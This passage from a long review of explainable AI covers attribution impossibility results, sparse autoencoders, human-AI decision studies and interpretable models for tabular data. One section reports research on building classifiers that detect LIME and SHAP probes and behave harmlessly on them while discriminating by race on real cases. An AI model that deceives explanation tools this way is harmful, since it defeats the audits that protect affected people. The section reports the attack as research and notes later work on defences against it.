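### A proof that some attributions can do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with networks A and B is general. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature gets the number its own curve would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both definitions.

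The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

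Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Take the user's lowest chance of being right among models where the output rises, and the lowest among models where it falls. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The proof relies on the fact that, whatever the model does near the input, changing its behaviour far away can give the feature any attribution.

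A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's estimate of patient survival.

This may be a worst case that ordinary training never produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how each network actually responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained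 on tables are often simple enough for a local method to work. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a model based on a weighted sum. Attributions seem to be least reliable for complex models, which most need explaining.

A user with a precise question can often skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of an X-ray classifier would be enough to test whether it responds to a watermark covering ten pixels. If a 5% change in those pixels changed the output by more than 1%, the test would detect it over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, ordinary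 attributions can fail even for very simple functions, but attributions to groups of features can succeed.

### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

The problems so far arise even when developers are honest, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can also mislead these methods deliberately. Both methods test a model on altered copies of the input, many of which look nothing like real cases. For a lender, one copy might describe a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The developer can train a detector to recognise such copies, then build a system that discriminates by race on real people but uses a harmless feature on the copies. LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues demonstrated the attack on data including the COMPAS records, where they counted how often each feature ranked among the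 top three in the explanations.

LIME's fit score would not expose this deception. The score depends on the altered copies, where the system behaves well, so the fit could be excellent. Researchers were still proposing defences six years later, in *SHLIME* (2025). A dishonest lender may not need to tamper with the model, since it could run several honest methods and publish whichever explanation looks best. Hullman reports von Luxburg's conclusion that laws giving people a right to an explanation offer little protection when the company's interests conflict with theirs.

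### Reading the inside of a network

Some methods examine a network's internal workings directly instead of inferring them from inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for doing this in language models. For each piece of text, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. An autoencoder converts the list into a few active features, then rebuilds the original list from them. For example, it might turn 2,000 numbers into 50 active features out of a possible 16,000. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, such as "legal language".

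The recovered features together approximate the activations but never match them exactly, and each feature's name is inferred from examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues' complaint about LIME's settings applies here too, since nobody has formally established how the chosen sparsity affects what the features mean.

Steering a model by strengthening one of its features can test an explanation of that feature. If the feature really represents legal language, the output should become more legalistic. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) and Bhalla and colleagues (2024) found sparse autoencoders to be poor at steering and worse than simpler baselines. The standard is low, because people can often steer a language model just by putting a request in the prompt. Google DeepMind's negative results from March 2025 support the same conclusion, and they are stronger evidence because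 the team had been working on the method.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that prompts and similar baselines work only when someone already knows what to look for, whereas an autoencoder may find a concept nobody had thought of. Steering comparisons do not test this ability. Poor steering also does not prove that a feature is misnamed, since the feature may track legal language correctly while the model uses other activations to produce it. But a lender who wants to explain a refusal needs to know which features caused the decision, and the cause could be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

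## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer who can accept or overrule a model's recommendation needs an explanation that helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones. Experiments on explanations measure four different outcomes:

- whether people can predict the model's output for a new case
- whether they notice when the model is wrong
- whether they make better decisions than they would without the explanation
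- whether they trust the model or feel that they understand it

Success on one does not guarantee success on another, as the collapsed-lung study and the reviewer-matching test showed.

### Showing people a simple formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. The screen either showed the weights or hid them, so the "black box" was a simple formula that participants could not see.

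In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose formula was hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants. The people who saw the two-feature formula also said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this made no difference to their estimates.

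Seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting a large pricing error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting errors. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped that step. The problem returned, but it largely disappeared among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the eight-feature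 formula, which put the most information on the screen, made the worst predictions of both the model's output and the prices.

The participants were laypeople pricing apartments with one kind of model, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The experiments also give a reason to use readable models. The researchers knew which apartment would fool the model because they could read the formula and see that it overvalued bathrooms. People who study a model before anyone uses it have time to look for such flaws, but showing users the formula next to every case may just give them more to read.

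### Black boxes that people understood as well as simple models

Both sides of the argument about the performance gap usually assume that simple models are easier to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on two public-policy datasets, with 168 participants for each. People who worked in education used models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of its students. People who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which quarter of houses to inspect.

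Each participant used one black-box model and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, either with or without a SHAP chart for the case on screen. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. In every version, participants also saw how important each feature was to the model overall. For each model, they did three things:

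1. They read about a student or house and said how the model would classify it.
2. They read about another case, along with the model's output, and picked the feature that mattered most to the model overall.
3. They rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black-box and interpretable models on either of the first two tasks. Participants in both studies rated the interpretable models as more confusing, and those in the housing study also felt they understood them less well. Bell and colleagues play this down in their discussion, where they report no difference on any of the four measures, but the statistics in their appendix clearly show these differences.

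People who saw a linear formula were good at naming the most important feature but relatively poor at working out the answer for a single case. People who saw a decision tree did worst at naming the most important feature. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram, although one lower down can matter more. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people with the linear formula chose the house's grade as most important. The 76 people with the tree mostly split among three features, which received 30, 24 and 20 votes.

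Bell and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy and precision, which is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. They measured precision among the 25% of cases that each model ranked highest, because the school and the assessors could act on only that many.

| Model | Did participants use it? | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
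|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (black box) | Yes | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| XGBoost, a form of boosted trees (black box) | No | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | Yes | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Linear regression | Yes | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | No | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be both the most accurate and the most explainable, but their evidence that the same model can be both is weak. The seven-point lead in precision on the housing data came from XGBoost, which no participant used. Participants used a random forest, which in both studies only tied on precision with the best interpretable model in the survey.

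The user results are still hard for both sides to explain. If black boxes are less explainable, people should have done worse with them, and if simple models always explain better, people should have done better with the formula and the tree. But a non-significant difference does not prove that the models were equally easy to understand, especially when each person did each task only once per model. Even the random forest without SHAP came with a ranking of its features, so nobody used a completely unexplained black box. A teacher might also guess, without knowing how the model worked, that it would flag a student with poor first-year grades. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misunderstood the second task and named the most important feature for the individual case, which probably lowered the scores.

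They say their participants learned what a model does without learning how it works. That may be enough for a teacher allocating tutoring places, but it would not let a loan applicant check the reason for her rejection.

### Can explanations make people and AI better together?

By 2020, several experiments had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's advice and explanations 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

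Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

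One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was a short written argument. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. No style of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

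People liked some of the explanations anyway. The most popular version for beer reviews used phrases chosen by humans and, whenever the AI was unsure, also highlighted evidence for the other answer. People who saw this version were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, but 70% of them said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of the confidence-only group.

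### How explanations lead to over-reliance

Explanations can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. On beer reviews and logic questions, however, it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A faithful explanation, one that correctly shows what an AI relied on, can still mislead people about whether the AI's answer is right. Suppose a beer review opens with praise but ends by panning the beer. If an AI wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the opening words it relied on, a reader who stops there will agree with the label.

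The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Take a task with two possible answers, and let *a* be the AI's accuracy. If an explanation makes people accept right advice *r* percentage points more often and wrong advice *w* points more often, their accuracy changes by

*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *w*

When an AI is right 84% of the time, accepting its correct advice 1 percentage point more often and its wrong advice 5 points more often changes people's accuracy by 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04 points, which no experiment of this size would detect. When an AI is right 87% of the time, an explanation that made people accept all advice 10 points more often would raise their accuracy by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points, even though they would be no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. An experiment that pairs people with a much more accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look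 useful when it only persuades them to accept more advice.

Explanations can also mislead data scientists into placing too much trust in models they are considering for deployment, according to research by Kaur and colleagues that Bansal and colleagues cite. In a 2025 experiment with 160 people, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Bayreuth found that incorrect explanations harmed participants' reasoning and their performance with the AI. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an experiment with 136 people, also found that flawed explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it.

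Language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument by hand for every answer the AI might give, including the wrong ones, because they found no automated method that could do it. A language model can now do much the same on request. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe a ChatGPT summary of one of their own papers that gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two. The error was so plausible that Ehsan almost missed it.

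### What the pooled experiments show

Experiments have produced mixed results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that an AI's predictions tended to help people, but that adding explanations had no particular benefit. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, lists some in which explanations improved decisions or reduced over-reliance and others in which they had no effect.

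Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles, three times as many as the only earlier meta-analysis he found on the question. Among 4,589 participants, people with explained AI did better than people with no AI. A second comparison, of 7,706 participants who all had AI advice, isolated the effect of adding an explanation. The extra gain was small, and it tended to be larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort the result. The true benefit may therefore be smaller than the average across studies. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar examples, so the clearer definition of counterfactuals has not led to noticeably better decisions.

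A much larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It used AI agents to find and read experiments, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, mostly covered older kinds of AI and found a shortfall of 0.23.

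In *AutoAnalysis*, AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is encouraging for explanations by language models, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because the experiments being compared may also have used different tasks or stronger AI. The baseline is people working without AI, so explanations that only made people agree with a more accurate AI would produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

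### When explanations do help

One of the clearest successes involved experts working in their own field. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), researchers at ETH Zurich gave experts an AI's predictions either alone or with a heatmap. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was one-fifth of the rate without them. The heatmaps probably helped by showing experts where to look, so they could judge whether the AI was right without having to understand the model. Checking a highlighted area takes much less time than inspecting everything.

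Ehsan and Riedl argue that explanations fail when they take a lot of work to verify, tell people what they already know or give them nothing they can act on. For language models, they suggest breaking a question into smaller related ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets those wrong, the user has a reason to doubt its main answer. They cite earlier work in which such questions made people better at judging whether to trust a language model.

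Explanations may also do less harm when people can easily spot the AI's mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong about book reviews, but not when it was wrong in the other two tasks. Most people working alone had judged those book reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing several obvious mistakes.

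A good confidence score can help people make better decisions even without an explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 110 people received advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People did better when the confidence was more informative, and the four groups' average accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, yet people who used it also reached 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

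## How large is the accuracy gap on tables of data?

Loan applications, patient records and criminal histories usually come as tables, with one row per case and one column per fact. Interpretable models should do well on such data because the columns mean something to people. On many yes-or-no tasks, researchers have found little or no difference in accuracy between the best interpretable models and black boxes. On other tables, the gap is several points. Some of the largest benchmarks test only interpretable models or only black boxes, so they can't measure the gap.

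### Rule lists and scoring systems

Older algorithms build a rule list or decision tree one condition at a time. They pick whichever condition helps most at that moment and never go back, so the result can be longer and less accurate than it needs to be. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which Rudin helped to develop, searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

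If *λ* is 0.01, CORELS includes a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin gives an example learned from records in Broward County, Florida, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
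3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest.

A long set of rules can still give each person a short reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of 300 conditions, such as "one recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears". An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, because it is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her record. A regulator who wants to check the whole model must still read all 300.

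A scoring system adds up small whole numbers of points, so people can work out the result in their heads. Criminologists have designed them by hand since at least 1928, when the Burgess model predicted parole violations by giving offenders points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Doctors have developed hundreds. One shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but rounding can ruin the model. Three weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they exceed a weight of 1. The RiskSLIM algorithm avoids this by searching directly for the best whole-number weights between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each fact it uses. One of its scoring systems uses five facts, each adding or subtracting one point, to predict arrest within three years of release.

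### Adding up curves

Rules have sharp edges. The five-rule list for loans refuses some applicants with a credit score of 63 whom it would have approved with a score of 64. A generalised additive model (GAM) can change more gradually because it gives each feature a curve and adds up the heights of the curves. For a yes-or-no outcome, a GAM that also has terms for pairs of features takes the form

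log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of default, *β*₀ is a starting value, *f*ᵢ is the curve for feature *x*ᵢ, and *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when the risk is 50%. Adding contributions on this scale keeps the risk between 0% and 100%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

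Rule 4 rejected the applicant because she had young accounts and three recent credit applications. The middle column shows how a GAM would calculate her risk, using invented but plausible curves. The last column shows the same calculation with two applications instead of three.

| Term | Three applications | Two applications |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| No late payments | −0.4 | −0.4 |
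| Outside credit score of 70 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Debts at 40% of limits | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Accounts averaging 36 months old | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Number of recent applications | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Pair: account age and applications | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| **Total (log-odds)** | **−1.0** | **−1.5** |
| **Risk of default** | **27%** | **18%** |

The table looks like a SHAP explanation, but it is the model's entire calculation, so it is necessarily faithful to the model. The applicant can also choose her own comparison. For example, to see how much the third application counted against her, she can subtract one column from the other.

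Like rule 4, the pair term makes recent applications count for more when the accounts are young. Networks A and B, which had identical Shapley values, would look different as GAMs because their pair terms would differ. But there are soon too many pairs to read. The 23 facts in the FICO data give 23 curves and 253 possible pairs, so designers keep only the few pairs that help most. This kind of GAM also has no terms for effects that depend on three or more features at once. Boosted trees or a neural network can use such effects on tables where they matter.

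### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns its curves

Statisticians have fitted GAMs since the 1980s, usually with smooth curves. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a newer version that builds the curves from small decision trees, as boosted trees do. It comes with a free software package that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*. The restriction that makes it readable is that each tree may use only one feature. For the loan data, training goes roughly like this:

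1. The algorithm starts with flat curves, so that every applicant has the same predicted risk.
2. It compares the predictions with what happened and records the error for each applicant.
3. It fits a small tree to those errors using only the credit score. The tree might split the scores into three ranges and suggest a correction for each.
4. It adds a small fraction of each correction to the credit-score curve. With a learning rate of 0.01, a suggested correction of +0.5 raises that part of the curve by 0.005.
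5. It updates the errors, then does the same for debt, then for account age, and so on through all the features.
6. It returns to the credit score and goes round again, thousands of times.
7. It then looks for the pairs of features that explain the most remaining error and fits a grid for each of them in the same way.

Because the algorithm makes tiny corrections for each feature in turn, the order of the features hardly matters. People with low credit scores, for example, often have high debts too. If the algorithm fitted the credit score fully before it considered debt, the credit-score curve would account for most of the effect that the two share.

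For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, repeated on 100 random samples of the data. With 23 features, that is 115,000 small trees per sample. Nobody has to read the trees, because all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve, which the software keeps. Ordinary boosted trees don't add up to one curve per feature, because each tree mixes several features.

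An EBM's curve shows how the model uses a feature, which may differ from the feature's causal effect on the outcome. When two features are closely related, the data may not determine how much of their effect to assign to each curve.

### The asthma pattern

Readable curves can expose mistakes that don't show up in an accuracy score. In the best-known example, from the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a separate rule-learning system, trained on the same data, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

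Doctors knew that the lower predicted risk for pneumonia patients with asthma was dangerously misleading as a guide to treatment, and they knew why. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that took the prediction at face value might send them home. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the team could not tell what else it had learned, so they used a logistic regression instead.

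In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem using a GAM with pairwise terms, the forerunner of the EBM. The model showed the asthma pattern and similar ones for chest pain and heart disease, which also bring patients faster or more intensive treatment. Because each term is separate, experts could remove or redraw a misleading one without retraining the rest of the model.

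This makes measured accuracy a questionable standard. The asthma pattern was true of the hospitals' records, so a model that used it would score better on test patients from the same records. Correcting the model would make it safer but could lower its score. Even though the model was readable, someone with medical knowledge had to look at the term and see that it was wrong, and they might have missed a misleading pattern that looked sensible.

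### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She makes her strongest claim about structured data with meaningful features. Once such data is sensibly prepared, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods, such as neural networks and boosted trees, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists.

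Rudin's most famous example is the three-rule list from Broward County. It predicted correctly about as often as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, both for people who were arrested and for people who were not. She gives no percentages. The result is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but weak evidence about the performance gap, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. She also cites more relevant studies by Zeng and colleagues and by Tollenaar and van der Heijden, and reports that interpretable models in them were about as accurate as standard machine learning across many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

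The FICO competition is a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model that people could read directly, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on this data, but again gives no figures. *TIP* found a gap on the same data, but both results could be right if the single decision tree it tested was the wrong interpretable model to use.

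The same reasoning may reconcile Rudin with researchers in credit scoring who do see a trade-off. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) attributes the popularity of random forests and boosted trees to their better predictions, and warns that logistic regression may fall short. Logistic regression can fit only straight lines, whereas a GAM can fit curves and still be readable to a lender.

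Rudin's work for New York City's electricity grid suggests that interpretability can even improve accuracy. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the team read the models' results, found false assumptions and errors in the data, and prepared it again. The most accurate final models were sparse and used meaningful features. Benchmarks omit this process because they give every algorithm the same finished table.

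Rudin says that in her work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. Her testimony is useful, but she helped to build several of the models she cites, and a researcher known for interpretable models probably attracts problems that suit them. She also warns that machine-learning journals and conferences often reject papers that do not improve accuracy. This encourages researchers, including those who propose interpretable models, to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly.

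### What the benchmarks compare

Benchmarks that use many datasets leave less room for hand-picked examples. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables. They tuned all the models extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This rules out a slope like the one on DARPA's chart, but it doesn't mean the gap was zero on every table.

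A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from PMLB, a public collection. The task was to predict a number in 137 of the datasets and to choose between two categories in the other 79. The study included no black-box models, such as neural networks or boosted trees, so it cannot measure the performance gap, but it shows how much the choice of interpretable model matters.

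The choice of interpretable model mattered a great deal for predicting numbers. The EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came next, along with a GAM built from small neural networks and a regression that adds squares and products of the features. Decision trees and plain linear models ranked lower, so a researcher who used linear regression as the only interpretable model would find a larger accuracy gap than one who used the EBM. The EBM, symbolic regression and the neural GAM also ranked highest when the researchers tested models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data.

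For the two-category tasks, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other models' results overlapped too much to rank them clearly. Billa and colleagues sorted the datasets by size, by how far the two categories overlapped and by other properties, and found no reliable pattern. This fits Rudin's experience, since her examples, predicting arrest and default, are both two-category tasks. It also suggests that her examples may not carry over to predicting a price or a length of stay in hospital, where the form of the model seems to matter more.

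The study also compared ordinary decision trees with trees from an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. The optimal trees had far fewer branches and were only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times longer to train.

Black-box models for tables have meanwhile improved. For years, boosted trees were the usual choice. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets that took about 25 million runs, found that newer neural networks performed as well as boosted trees or better, as did tabular foundation models on small datasets. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given the rows of a new table that have known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes for the other rows without further training.

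TabPFN is the best-known example. Its developers trained version 2 on about 100 million artificial tables, according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page that tracks benchmark results. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it beat every competitor in their tests, and it took 2.8 seconds, while the competing ensembles were tuned for four hours. According to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, boosted trees are still often the better choice for tables with many categorical columns and for binary classification with more than about 44,000 rows. But the benchmark behind that advice did not include even logistic regression, so it cannot show how far behind an interpretable model would have been.

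The industry analyst AIMultiple included logistic regression when it tested newer foundation models on 19 datasets. On 15 of the 18 datasets with a single winner, the winner's lead over the runner-up was smaller than the normal variation in its own score from one part of the data to another. The runner-up may be another foundation model, so a small lead doesn't necessarily mean that an interpretable model came close. On a dataset about employees' access to company resources, the foundation model LimiX-2 reached an AUC of 89.8%, against 86.3% for logistic regression, the best of the older methods. This 3.5-point gap was well outside the normal variation. However, one column in that dataset has 7,518 different values, and logistic regression normally needs a separate weight for each, so the interpretable model would have been hard to read as well.

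In these results, the gap is at or near zero for reoffending and for the FICO loans, and a few points for some other tables. They don't establish a typical gap between a well-tuned EBM and the newest foundation models.

### When the table comes from text

Rudin limits her claim to data with meaningful features, and text shows why. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) took 40,000 Amazon reviews from four product categories and tried to predict each one's star rating. Each rating from one to five stars was equally common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

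They turned each review into a row of a table with one column per word. The number in a column is higher if the review uses the word often and lower if the word is common in all reviews. They trained logistic regression and a neural network on this table. They also used BERT, a language model that takes the review text itself as input. Other developers had already trained it to rate product reviews. Finally, they gave BERT's rating to the logistic regression as an extra column.

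| Product category | Logistic regression on words | Neural network on words | BERT | Logistic regression with BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 48.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Office products | 53.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| Cars | 49.9% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| Video games | 50.2% | 51.6% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

BERT beat logistic regression by 2.0 to 5.7 points. The neural network, which used the same word columns as logistic regression, beat it by only 0.3 points on average and lost to it on car products. A more complex model therefore gained almost nothing from the readable table. BERT's advantage came either from information the table had left out, such as the order of the words, or from its earlier training on other reviews, but the experiment can't separate the two. BERT dates from 2018, so a current language model might open a wider gap.

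The model in the last column closes the gap only by giving up interpretability. A person can see the weight on BERT's rating but not how BERT arrived at it, which breaks the rule that an interpretable model must have readable inputs. Atrey and colleagues' own interpretability score, where higher numbers mean harder to read, reflects this. They add up the scores of a model's parts, which gives 1.00 for BERT alone and 1.72 for the combination.

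Less readable features sometimes lowered accuracy. When the researchers replaced the word columns with Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers with no individual meaning, logistic regression became less accurate in all four categories. They conclude that accuracy tends to rise as interpretability falls, but only weakly and with many exceptions.

### When a small gap matters

How much a small gap matters depends on how many decisions a model makes and how serious each mistake is. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and loses $2,000 on the average mistake. If its interpretable model is half a percentage point less accurate than the best black box, it makes 500 more mistakes a year and loses an extra $1 million. A clinic that uses a model on 1,000 patients a year would make five more mistakes with the same gap, and it might accept them in return for a model that its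 doctors can check.

Two models with similar overall accuracy can also differ greatly on the cases that matter most. In the housing data that Bell and colleagues used, XGBoost was only one point more accurate overall than logistic regression, but ten points more precise among the quarter of houses that assessors would inspect.

Data-entry errors can also make a model less accurate in use than in a benchmark. Rudin points out that COMPAS requires so many answers that typing errors are common and sometimes affect bail decisions. If a clerk gets 1% of answers wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. For a rule list that needs only age, sex and number of earlier offences, it is 3%. Many of the errors in the long form would not change the score, but the rest could erase a model's small lead in a benchmark.

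### Who pays, and who profits

Closing the gap takes human work. Rudin accepts that when data are clean and complete, training a black box is much easier than building an interpretable model. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding, removing and rounding variables, and used RiskSLIM to help finish it. Researchers now routinely learn deep learning but rarely learn interpretable methods, and common software offers little help with them. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

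That may be true for society but still be little help to a small lender or hospital without such an analyst. Building an interpretable model takes specialist labour, and a fair comparison would spend the same number of hours on the black box, because better features would often improve it too. The best counterargument is Rudin's experience with the electricity grid, where readable models helped her team find out what was wrong with the data.

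Some of the work of building interpretable models is getting easier. An EBM needs no custom design and works on ordinary columns, so a team can train one about as easily as boosted trees. Someone who understands the subject still has to examine the curves, or a pattern like the asthma one will go unnoticed. But foundation models have also made black boxes easier to use, and a company that can get good predictions in seconds has less reason to spend weeks on anything else.

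Rudin also blames commercial incentives. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but it would struggle to sell a three-rule list that anyone can copy. Outsiders can also easily reconstruct a simple model from its outputs, which gives a seller a reason to make a secret model more complicated than necessary. The belief that accuracy requires complexity helps such companies because it makes secrecy look technically necessary. When the model makes a mistake, it harms a prisoner or patient rather than the seller.

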